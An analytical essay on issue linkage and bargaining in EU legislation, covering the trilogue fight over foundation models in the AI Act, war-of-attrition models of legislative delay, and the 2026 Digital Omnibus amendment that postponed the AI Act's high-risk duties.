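### Evidence from trade talks and EU laws

Trade policy offers some of the most favourable evidence for linkage. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) studied US negotiations with Japan and the EU from 1970 to 1999, focusing on agriculture, which governments have found especially hard to open to foreign competition. Statistical analysis indicated that both were more willing to liberalise farm trade when the structure of the talks tied it to trade in industrial goods. An earlier version, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001), explains that broader stakes prompt more domestic lobbying for liberalisation. Manufacturers who want access to foreign markets then have a reason to press their own government for farm concessions.

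Schoppa notes in *Agricultural Trade* that governments treated agriculture as a side issue in the Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s. They made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods, but Europe refused to change its farm policy and Japan kept many import quotas. The later Uruguay Round reduced barriers in both sectors. The comparison fits Davis's explanation, but governments may be more willing to link issues when they already expect a deal, which would make linkage look more effective than it is.

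Studies of EU lawmaking are more relevant to the choice between one broad AI law and several narrow ones, because they distinguish trades within a law from trades across laws. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge examined 48 Commission proposals to find out why governments so often support laws they could block, and offered logrolling across proposals as part of the explanation. *Levels of Linkage* disputes this and argues that governments mainly trade concessions within each law.

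That study covers 70 proposals. In the Council, 58 of them drew no opposing votes, although only 25 required unanimity. For each proposal, the researchers used data on governments' positions and priorities to measure how far governments with opposing views cared about different issues. Consensus was more likely when there was more potential for trades within the proposal. Opportunities to trade across proposals had no comparable effect. The results concern how widely governments supported a law, so they don't directly show that linkage saves bills that would otherwise fail.

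The study also draws on 146 interviews with national representatives from 2005 to 2010. Most of those who mentioned trades across laws called them rare, and many described them as a way to block laws. Germany, for example, helped Britain block a directive on temporary workers in exchange for support on another law. Trades across laws are also hard to arrange inside a government. An agriculture minister has little reason to accept a bad farming law so that the transport ministry can win on a different one. One diplomat called political support "a currency which is easily devalued". The interviewees may have missed deals that ministers made without them, or played down deals that made them look weak.

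Negotiators routinely traded concessions within a single law. During talks on a directive to open up trade in services, governments that wanted more competition accepted a weaker legal principle. In return, more protectionist governments let the Commission check national laws for barriers.

The negotiations on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, show how negotiators can find trades within a disputed issue. Some governments wanted companies to replace dangerous chemicals, while others wanted to allow them under adequate controls. The Council presidency divided the question into smaller parts. Adequate control became the general rule, but companies had to find substitutes for the most toxic substances on a list. Each side could therefore gain something without splitting the law.

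Trades within a law also seem to be faster. In *Time is of the essence*, Kirpsza (2022) analysed how long the EU took to adopt 599 controversial acts proposed and enacted between 1999 and 2009. Laws passed sooner when negotiators traded issues within a single proposal and later when they made a package deal covering several proposals. Since the sample includes only laws that passed, it can't show whether either method prevents failure. Negotiators may save multi-law packages for the hardest disputes, which would take longer in any case.

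In *Quid Pro Quo* (2023), Kirpsza found a similar difference for member states. Trades within a law brought the results closer to what governments wanted, while packages across laws moved them further away. Parliament still has a reason to seek packages across laws, because its amendments were more likely to succeed when it bundled several proposals (Kirpsza, *How to Win the Brussels Game?*, 2018).

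Urgency can also give Parliament leverage. *Package deals in EU legislative politics* examines 1,465 proposals that the EU finished work on between May 1999 and April 2007. Package deals depended on how urgent a proposal was and whether it distributed money. Governments got laws adopted on time and gained control over their financial side, while Parliament gained influence over some of the EU's most expensive policies.

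It is less clear how linkage works when every government has a veto. *Institutional Arrangements and Logrolling* (Aksoy, 2012) found that governments changed position less often on EU proposals that required unanimity than on those a majority could pass. A likely reason is that a government with a veto can wait for others to change position. The number of issues in a proposal also affected how often governments changed position and why.

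These findings suggest that splitting a broad AI law into separate bills carries a risk. If the parts still depend on each other politically, negotiators have to make trades across several bills instead of within one, which EU governments seem to find harder. One bill may also have to wait for another, as the AI liability directive did for the AI Act.

### How to tell whether a link helps

One way to judge a link is to ask whether the player who refuses a smaller bill would lose from it. B refuses a bill on testing alone because B would lose 2, so removing the link there would prevent a useful exchange. But when B refuses a safety-only bill from which it would gain 2, the link only helps B get more.

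B's earlier behaviour offers some evidence of these values. If B has voted for similar safety provisions before, or has already agreed to the text of the current ones, B probably doesn't need something in return for supporting them. In April 2026, some EU negotiators made the postponement of the AI Act's duties, which was already agreed, wait for new product rules. By this test, they were probably using the postponement as leverage, though they may also have believed that the two questions belonged together.

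A helpful link should also be hard to break once both sides have agreed to it. Putting both sides' gains in one bill with one vote makes the link harder to break than relying on promises about future bills. The gains should not come mainly at the expense of people who have no vote on the deal, and they must be large enough to justify delaying any part that could already pass.

The same bill can contain both useful and harmful links. Suppose a broad AI bill combines the safety provisions, worth 4 to A and 2 to B, with mandatory testing and research money. The whole bill is worth 7 to A and 5 to B. Legislators could pass the safety provisions as one bill and the other two parts together as another, and A and B would each get as much as they would from the broad bill. If legislators split it into three bills, only the safety provisions would pass.

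To divide a bill safely, drafters therefore need to know which provisions each side accepts only in exchange for something else. Negotiators have reasons to hide this. For example, if A admits that the safety provisions are worth 7 to it, B learns that A would accept B's version of the disputed clause to get them.

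## Trilogues and the 2023 dispute over foundation models

In the EU, negotiators make most of these exchanges behind closed doors, in trilogues. The trilogue on the AI Act broke down in November 2023 over foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. The negotiators had already agreed on many of the less controversial parts of the Act, but these had to wait.

### Inside a trilogue

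Parliament and the Council each need a mandate, which is an agreed position on the Commission's proposal, before they negotiate. In Parliament, the lead committee usually adopts the mandate, and the other members rarely overturn it. Del Monte reports that between 2019 and 2024 members challenged 20 of 187 committee mandates and failed every time. In another 93 cases, including the AI Act on 14 June 2023, the full Parliament voted on the text first, and its amendments became the mandate.

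The government that holds the Council presidency negotiates on behalf of all 27 member states. The presidency rotates every six months. Spain held it in the second half of 2023, and Belgium took over in January 2024. The presidency needs enough governments to support the deal in the final vote, so when the talks go beyond its mandate, it asks the governments' ambassadors for a new mandate.

Two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, led Parliament's team on the AI Act because two committees shared responsibility for it. In trilogues, the Commission explains and defends its proposal. Several dozen people can attend a trilogue, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and completed an inquiry into trilogues in 2016.

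The negotiators work from a table called the four-column document. The first three columns hold the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, often line by line. The fourth starts empty, and the negotiators fill it with compromise text as the talks go on. Parliament and the Council then vote on the completed fourth column.

Civil servants from the three institutions do much of this work in technical meetings, and the politicians then have to endorse the results. Parliament and Council staff also meet bilaterally. Del Monte notes that the line between technical and political questions is not always clear.

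### Why settled articles have to wait

Negotiators follow the maxim that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The Ombudsman, who inspected the files of two finished laws, one on mortgage credit and one on clinical trials, explained that one side may give way on one part of a bill because it expects the other to give way on a later part. If the other side doesn't, the first can take back its concession.

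This custom protects whoever concedes first, as a single vote on the whole package does in a logroll. Because its concession is provisional, Parliament can agree early to a weaker rule on AI in hiring, in the hope of getting a testing duty later.

The drawback is that a negotiator who refuses to settle one article also holds up all the finished ones. Threatening to do so becomes more effective as the talks progress, because the other side has more to lose.

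The maxim is only a custom, so Parliament and the Council could agree to delete a disputed article and vote on the rest, but only if both preferred the shorter law.

Secrecy helps keep concessions provisional. The Ombudsman accepted that if an early concession became public, people might regard it as "set in stone", and negotiators might then stop making serious concessions. She therefore proposed that the institutions publish the four-column documents as soon as possible after the talks end. She also proposed that they publish calendars, summary agendas and the names of the politicians responsible. Nearly a decade later, the environmental law group ClientEarth still called the negotiations "highly opaque" in *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025).

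The institutions don't write joint minutes of trilogues. Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining over the AI Act comes from leaked papers and from participants, who had an interest in how their side's position looked.

### Research on trilogues and delay

Trilogues have mostly replaced the later readings of EU bills. 28% of the laws adopted in the 1999 to 2004 term passed at first reading, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. The share reached 89% in the 2014 to 2019 term and stayed close to that in the next term.

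*The informal politics of codecision* (Bressanelli and Heritier, 2014) reports that these early agreements are not confined to technical, urgent or uncontested laws. It presents data that Christine Reh and colleagues collected on all 797 laws concluded under the procedure between 1999 and 2009. Reh and colleagues' 2013 analysis linked early agreements to a heavier workload, more participants and greater complexity, which suggests that negotiators use them to save effort.

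Early deals save time overall by skipping one or two readings, but they can make the first reading longer. *Time to Decide* (Toshkov and Rasmussen, 2012) examined 899 proposals from 1999 to 2009. Among all the completed proposals, first readings that ended in an early deal took about 8% longer, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for a general lengthening of first readings after 2004. Among 45 important and controversial bills, first readings that ended in an early deal took 55% longer than those of bills settled at second reading, or 46% longer after the same adjustment. First readings in this sample averaged 12 months, so the larger estimate amounts to more than six extra months.

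This makes sense if negotiators must settle in one round what they could otherwise leave for a second. But a sample of 45 is small, and the bills were not randomly assigned to early or late agreement. The study measured disagreement between and within the institutions because some bills may simply have been harder to agree on.

A bill's size also affects how long it takes to pass. In *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU*, Hurka and Haag (2019) summarise their study of 889 Commission proposals published between 2009 and 2018. They measured size by counting recitals, paragraphs, points and similar units. Larger proposals took much longer to pass, and the effect peaked after about two years. Hurka and Haag expected this because a longer text means more work and more opportunities to bargain. Links within a proposal and to existing EU laws had a much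 smaller and later effect.

These results give some support to splitting a broad AI law, but they compare different proposals rather than one proposal before and after a split. Four bills of 25 articles might take as much work as one bill of 100. The four bills would also need more references to each other, although Hurka and Haag's results suggest that this would add less time than size does.

The AI Act was slow to pass, even for a large EU law. The 2021 proposal had 85 articles and the final Act has 113. It took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, compared with an average of 24 months for laws adopted in the 2019 to 2024 term, excluding those passed under the urgent procedure.

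### How foundation models got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its uses and had no rules for models that could serve almost any use. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the Council approached such models. Under Slovenia's presidency in late 2021, the Council added an article that would regulate general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. The French presidency proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency went further, proposing that such AI meet all the high-risk requirements.

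The Council adopted its mandate on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament had another six months to react, and its mandate contained a new Article 28b, with duties for every foundation model regardless of the risk category of its eventual use. The Council's rules still depended on how someone might use a model, so the two sides entered the trilogue with different ideas of what to regulate.

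According to DLA Piper, by July 2023 the negotiators had agreed on less controversial matters, including the duties of providers and users of high-risk systems, technical standards and the bodies that check compliance. By custom, none of this could become law until they had settled the rest.

Negotiators seemed close to a deal on foundation models at the trilogue of 24 October. Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules and accepted a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 5 November, the Spanish presidency circulated a draft that would require all makers of foundation models to document their models' abilities and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and submit to audits.

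The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should set the criteria for identifying the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the Act taking effect. Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act.

### The breakdown of November 2023

At a Council working party meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators reportedly cut short a meeting with the presidency because there was nothing left to discuss, and the talks broke down on 10 November.

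Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change to pressure from national AI companies, chiefly the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Both feared the rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had just received a $500 million funding commitment, but the leading American companies had far more money, data and computing power.

In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. Developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, which are short data sheets on a model's intended uses and tests for bias. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

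Critics replied that this would leave the most influential developers almost unregulated. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) objects that the plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability to the thousands of smaller companies and public agencies that build on these models. This is a strong objection to regulating only uses, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can test how well it works on its own patients but can't easily examine the training data or security of the underlying model. The article also blames heavy lobbying by large technology companies, which may help explain the three governments' change of position but doesn't settle whether their argument was right.

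The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It kept the two tiers but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All makers of such models would have to provide model cards. Makers of models that posed a systemic risk, measured at first by the computing power used to train them, would have further monitoring duties. As a concession to the three governments, the Commission added voluntary codes of practice, and its text mentioned no sanctions.

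Parliament would accept codes of practice only in addition to binding duties. At a technical meeting on 27 November, its negotiators asked for binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of practice, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate on 1 December, five days before the last trilogue of the year.

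### Could three governments have blocked the Act?

The EU had about 448 million people on 1 January 2023, according to Eurostat, its statistical office. About 84 million lived in Germany, 68 million in France and 59 million in Italy, together 47% of the total. The other 24 states therefore had 53%, less than the 65% usually needed to pass a law.

But the EU treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four states, so three cannot block a law no matter how many people they represent. France, Germany and Italy could not have blocked the AI Act alone, but any fourth government could have completed the minority by voting against it or abstaining.

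| Governments withholding support | Population (millions) | Share of the EU | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 211 | 47% | No, there are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 212 | 47% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Cyprus, Malta | 154 | 34% | No, the share is too small |
| Germany, France, Greece, Estonia | 164 | 37% | Yes |

Italy's support therefore mattered a great deal. With Italy, the group needed only one more state of any size, whereas France and Germany alone would have needed at least two more states with a combined population of over 4.5 million.

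The last row of the table is a real case from February 2024, when these four governments withheld support from a provisional deal on the working conditions of people who find jobs through digital platforms. Parliament's activity report lists the deal among several trilogue deals that at first lacked a majority in the Council. Greece and Estonia changed their minds in March, and the law passed without the support of France or Germany.

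In theory, Spain could have tried to outvote the three largest member states on the AI Act. This would have been risky, because all 24 other governments would have had to vote in favour. Some of them had their own complaints about the text, especially on policing, and governments usually prefer consensus. The three governments were powerful mainly because they could easily find a fourth to help them block the law.

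### The session of 6 to 8 December

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and ran for 22 hours. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reports that when the negotiators stopped the next day, they had agreed in principle on foundation models, starting with transparency duties, but not on police use of AI.

The hardest question was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Parliament's mandate banned all live use in public places and allowed police to use it on recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. Governments wanted more exceptions. Benifei was willing to consider some if an independent body supervised the police, so that the state would not be checking its own compliance.

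Baccini reports that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on policing. The two sides resumed talks on the morning of 8 December and reached a deal late that night. Official chronologies date the deal to 9 December.

### Who gave up what

The compromise left each side with part of what it had asked for.

| Question | Parliament's position | Governments' position | Final Act |
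|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose models | Binding | A code of conduct, according to France, Germany and Italy | Binding, with fewer duties for many open-source models |
| Duties for the most powerful models | Binding tests and security rules | Codes of practice only, according to the presidency in late November | Binding, but companies can use a code of practice to show compliance |
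| Who defines the most powerful models | The Act itself | The Commission, after the Act takes effect | The Act sets a threshold and the Commission can change it |
| Live biometric identification by police | Complete ban | A ban with broad exceptions | A ban with listed exceptions and prior authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | A ban for police, border control, workplaces and schools | Regulation instead of a ban | A ban in workplaces and schools only |

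Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can dispute the classification, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In December 2023, experts thought that GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the threshold. Mistral's released models were far below it, so France could accept strict duties that did not yet affect its leading AI company.

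France, Germany and Italy failed to keep binding rules for models out of the Act. In return for accepting these rules, they got a high threshold and exemptions for open-source models. The Act also kept codes of practice, which the three countries had preferred, as a way for companies to show that they meet the binding duties. Parliament dropped its demand that all foundation models meet its strictest requirements, but it got enforceable duties and a threshold written into the law.

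The dispute over the threshold shows that negotiators can combine two positions that seem to conflict. Parliament wanted legislators to set the threshold, and the Council wanted the Commission to be able to adapt it as technology changed. The Act sets an initial number and lets the Commission change it later.

Parliament gave up more on policing. Article 5 allows live identification for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The police normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it but must apply within 24 hours. Each state must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Parliament kept several other bans, including the one on scraping facial images.

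### Did one issue nearly sink the Act?

The best evidence that the dispute over foundation models stalled the Act comes from people involved in the negotiations. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP that when Parliament's team walked out, the Act's chances had looked like "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, he put them at 50-50. Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" question. France, Germany and Italy had also reopened a compromise that seemed nearly finished, with only weeks left before the last planned trilogue.

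The dispute over foundation models seriously threatened the AI Act's timetable, but it is less clear that it threatened the law itself. Zenner's even odds were for finishing the Act before the European elections of June 2024, and Parliament can resume unfinished bills after an election. After the 2019 elections, its leaders considered 44 bills on which the old Parliament had not adopted a first-reading position. They resumed work on 34, restarted three, and asked the Commission to withdraw only seven. The AI Act would probably have survived too, though the new Parliament might have wanted a different text.

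Foundation models were not the only dispute. Days after the breakdown, Tudorache listed three groups of unresolved questions: foundation models, police use of biometric identification, and the division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU. Negotiators also disagreed about copyright and about when companies could be exempt from the high-risk rules. They agreed in principle on foundation models on 7 December but reached a deal on the Act only after settling the police question, so both issues were obstacles.

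Tudorache described the three groups as "interlinked" and wanted to solve them in parallel. One link was that Parliament wanted a new EU-level AI Office to examine the documentation of powerful models, so the rules for models affected how much work an EU regulator would have. This made the dispute partly cross-cutting, even though legislators could have deleted the chapter on models and still had a workable law on everything else.

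The evidence of trading is strongest within each group of issues. DLA Piper cites a news report that described members of Parliament as considering narrow uses of facial recognition "in exchange for other bans", and the final text fits that description. It is less clear whether Parliament gave way on policing because governments had given way on foundation models. The order of events is consistent with such a trade, but also with two separate compromises by tired negotiators, and there are no public minutes to settle the question.

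The dispute over foundation models continued after the deal. President Emmanuel Macron criticised the rules for models within days, and France and Germany withheld their support into the new year. On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text. France and Germany may have concluded that they could not find enough allies to block it, or that they had already won enough concessions.

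If the negotiators had removed foundation models from the Act in November, they would still have had to settle the police question, and Parliament would have had less to show its members in return for the exceptions it accepted. The Commission could have proposed a separate law on models later, but France, Germany and Italy would have had little reason to support it. If that bill had failed, developers would have had no binding duties under it, which was close to what the three governments had asked for. But in the broad Act, blocking the rules for models meant holding up a law that all three said they wanted. The duties to test the most powerful models and report serious incidents might therefore not have passed on their own.

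## Deadlines and the cost of waiting: the 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

The negotiators who nearly lost the AI Act in November 2023 wanted to finish before the European elections, but no law required them to. In 2026 the Act itself set the deadline. Its duties for high-risk AI in hiring, credit and other sensitive areas would start to apply on 2 August, although the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone those duties, but their argument over machinery and medical devices held up the postponement. Such a delay hurts both sides, but waiting can still make sense for each of them.

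### Delay as a war of attrition

A war of attrition is a contest in which both sides keep suffering losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. Biologists used the model to describe fights between two animals. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses it to explain why governments let deficits and inflation grow for years even though every party agrees that both have to end. The parties disagree about who should pay, so each waits for the others to accept the larger share.

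One of their examples is France after the First World War. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, Socialists wanted a tax on capital, and together they stopped the plan. Inflation rose sharply and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré's government stabilised the franc in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had offered in 1924.

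The simplest version of the model has two equal sides who know what is at stake. Let V be what a side gains if the other gives way first, and c what it loses with each month of waiting. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives how long they hold out. A side that waits one more day loses a day's worth of c and has some chance of winning V. Neither side would give way if the expected gain were larger than the loss, and neither would wait if it were smaller, so a long contest is possible only when the two are equal. Each side therefore gives way at a rate of c/V per month. With two sides, the dispute ends at a rate of 2c/V, so the expected delay is V/(2c) months.

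With V = 12 and c = 1, each side has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of giving way in any month, and the expected delay is six months. If an approaching deadline raises c to 4, the expected delay falls to a month and a half. But the two sides' combined cost of waiting is still 12 on average, as much as the prize is worth, because each side bears a cost of 4 a month for a month and a half instead of 1 a month for six months.

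The formula describes only one way the contest can go. One side might instead give way immediately because it is sure the other never will. Levin also points out that if the sides value the prize differently, the formula makes the side that values it more more likely to lose. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that the drawn-out contest disappears if the costs of waiting fluctuate at random and the sides differ in what they get by giving up. The six weeks therefore illustrate how the cost of waiting matters, but they are not a forecast.

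Alesina and Drazen assume instead that neither side knows how much waiting harms the other. Each side learns from how long the other holds out, because an opponent who hasn't yet given in probably suffers little from waiting. In this version, too, the dispute ends sooner when waiting does more harm and later when the burden is divided more unequally.

In their model, a deadline can also make some groups hold out longer. Suppose the government threatens to impose a settlement that everyone hates if the groups are still deadlocked on a certain date. A group that would have given way shortly before that date now prefers to wait until it arrives. If both groups give way that day, a coin toss decides which one bears the larger share of the burden, so waiting offers an even chance of avoiding it.

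Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) later used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries in *Who Adjusts and When?* They found that governments were more likely to stabilise their finances during a crisis, soon after taking office and when they had a large majority. This fits the idea that stalemates end when waiting becomes more harmful, although a crisis can also change what people want.

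### Why lasting deals are worth waiting for

V also depends on how long the winner will enjoy the better terms. Fearon (1998) made this point about treaties in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. States must first agree on one of several possible deals and then keep to it. If they care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats today loses years of cooperation. But better terms are then also worth more, so each state holds out longer to get them.

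In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. If they don't agree at once, the expected delay is (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]), where x − y is the difference in value between a state's better and worse deals, c1 and c2 are the two states' losses from having no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If x − y is 0.2 and each state's loss is 0.1, the expected delay is 0.2/r, which is two years at a discount rate of 10% a year and four years at 5%.

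The simpler formula gives a similar result. Suppose the better terms are worth 1 a month for as long as they last, and ignore discounting.

| How long the terms last | V | Expected delay if waiting costs 1 a month | Expected delay if waiting costs 4 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 16 months | 16 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 years | 120 | 5 years | 15 months |

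The 2026 amendments contained both kinds of provision. The postponement for hiring and credit systems would last 16 months, while a decision about which law governs AI in medical devices could last for decades. By Fearon's reasoning, the medical device decision was the one to fight over. But laws are less permanent than they look. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act only 16 months after its publication.

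### The proposal and the two mandates

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a bill that makes many changes to existing laws at once. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Act was in trouble because the standards were late and governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce it. The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in products, the duties would start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

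Much of the bill dealt with matters other than timing. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, extend some of the relief for small companies to mid-sized ones and give its AI Office more supervisory powers. Providers who had judged their own systems not to be high-risk would no longer have to register them. The Commission called the changes technical and prepared no separate impact assessment, which some stakeholders disputed. It estimated that businesses would save up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it from the change on staff training.

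In early March the AI Office's powers seemed to be the main obstacle. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that Parliament's political groups were considering two separate votes to get around the impasse. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

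Both mandates replaced the Commission's flexible start with the same fixed dates and restored the registration duty in a simpler form. They also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban, which Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

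The Council and Parliament disagreed about products covered by sectoral laws. The Council asked the Commission only for guidance to help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and their sectoral law. Parliament wanted the sectoral laws to take over and the Commission to update those laws where they left gaps, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

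### What moving a law to Section B would have changed

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products, such as medical devices, whose safety laws are listed in Section A of Annex I. The maker of an insulin pump controlled by high-risk AI therefore has to follow both the medical device rules and the Act.

Section B covers products such as aircraft, cars, trains and ships. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products, but the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sectoral law. If legislators had moved medical devices to Section B, the pump's maker would have had one set of rules to follow. The AI duties would have applied to the maker only after the Commission had written them into those rules.

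DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, argued for moving all the Section A laws in *AI omnibus: a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). One of its arguments is that the bodies that certify medical devices or machines are already short of capacity, and are not automatically qualified or willing to assess AI under a second law.

The bill's main purpose was to give the standards time to catch up, but opponents worried that it would harm them and leave gaps in protection. *AI Act Omnibus* (Casovan, 2026) quotes Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European work on AI standards and feared that a structural change "would invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work.

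In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate bill on health products, but Casovan reports that it did not support Parliament's broader change in April.

### Why the talks failed on 28 April

The second and last scheduled trilogue on the bill took place on 28 April, under the Cypriot presidency of the Council. According to a report that Bracy cites, the talks broke down at around two in the morning, when the Council refused to move the sectoral laws to Section B.

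The August deadline put limited pressure on the supporters of that change because, under the original Act, the high-risk duties for AI in products would not start until 2 August 2027. The duties due in August 2026 covered systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and most makers of those systems had no stake in the rules for machines. A longer fight would therefore have hurt other companies before it hurt those that stood to gain from it. After the breakdown, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, welcomed "another opportunity to get the AI Act right" and put the compliance costs at stake at up to €31 billion. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament, said that companies which had done their homework now faced "regulatory chaos".

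Public promises may also have made it harder to give way. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had told chief executives that he would try to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible. In one version of the model in Levin's notes, each side might be the kind that never gives up. The side with less to gain from winning then has a reason to drop out at the start, so looking stubborn is an advantage.

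The negotiators also had to reach a deal well before the deadline, because lawyers then had to check the text, and Parliament and the Council had to vote on it. These steps took 81 days. At that pace, a deal after 13 May would have come into force too late, though the institutions could perhaps have moved faster.

### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators settled the dispute on 7 May by treating machinery differently from the other products. Machinery now follows its own EU safety law, the Machinery Regulation, instead of the AI Act's overlapping duties. The Act still applies to the other Section A products, such as medical devices and toys, but the Commission can reduce the overlap. The negotiators also helped manufacturers in general by narrowing the definition of "safety component". An AI function that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically makes a product high-risk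 if its failure would not endanger anyone.

| Products | What the Commission can do | What applies if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts | The Machinery Regulation as it stands |
| Other Section A products | Limit overlapping AI Act requirements through implementing acts | The sectoral law and the AI Act |

The last column matters because a delay by the Commission affects the two halves of the deal differently. Machine builders would keep their exemption without extra AI requirements, while makers of medical devices would still have to follow both sets of rules.

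A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes, under a power given by a law, to supplement or amend the less essential parts of that law. Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting. An implementing act sets out how to apply a law in the same way everywhere. National experts vote on it in a committee, and Parliament has no veto.

Both instruments let negotiators pass a law while they still disagree about part of its content. In May they agreed that machinery should have a level of protection equivalent to the AI Act's, and left the Commission to work out what that requires. This also gave them less to fight over, because winning better terms today is worth less (V is smaller) if the Commission can revise them later. Each side may also expect the Commission to agree with it, although at most one can be right.

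The drawback is that a bad rule becomes harder to stop. During the trilogue, either institution could block weak rules for machines by refusing to agree. To stop a delegated act, opponents need an absolute majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments. If the Commission proposes no AI requirements for machines, opponents have no act to object to. According to Bracy, the consumer organisation BEUC warned that future delegated acts could undermine existing safeguards.

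Supporters of the broader change still have other chances to get it. The Commission's bill on health products would move medical devices to Section B, and the Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws.

### Adoption and the new dates

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. Because the bill now also amended the Machinery Regulation, legislators had to add that law to its title, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline,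 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties in sensitive areas such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
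| National test environments for AI, known as regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on nudification apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The ban also covers video and audio, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put such a system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against this use. The ban also applies to anyone who uses a system for this purpose, according to the European Parliament.

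Both mandates contained a version of this ban in March, but it could not become law while the dispute over machines was open. The failure to agree on 28 April delayed it by nine days. Still, the ban benefited greatly from being in a bill that legislators felt they had to finish by August. The whole omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, while the AI Act itself had taken more than three years. Even with so much support, a separate ban would probably have taken longer, because it would have needed its own proposal from the Commission and would have had to wait behind other bills.

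### The bill that would only have moved the dates

On 16 February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE urged Parliament and the Council to request a separate proposal containing only the postponement and to adopt it under an accelerated procedure. They could then debate the other reforms without a deadline. The association proposed the same dates that they later chose. It warned that if the postponement and the reforms stayed in one bill, legislators would choose "urgency over quality", because they would have to accept whatever reforms they could finish by August.

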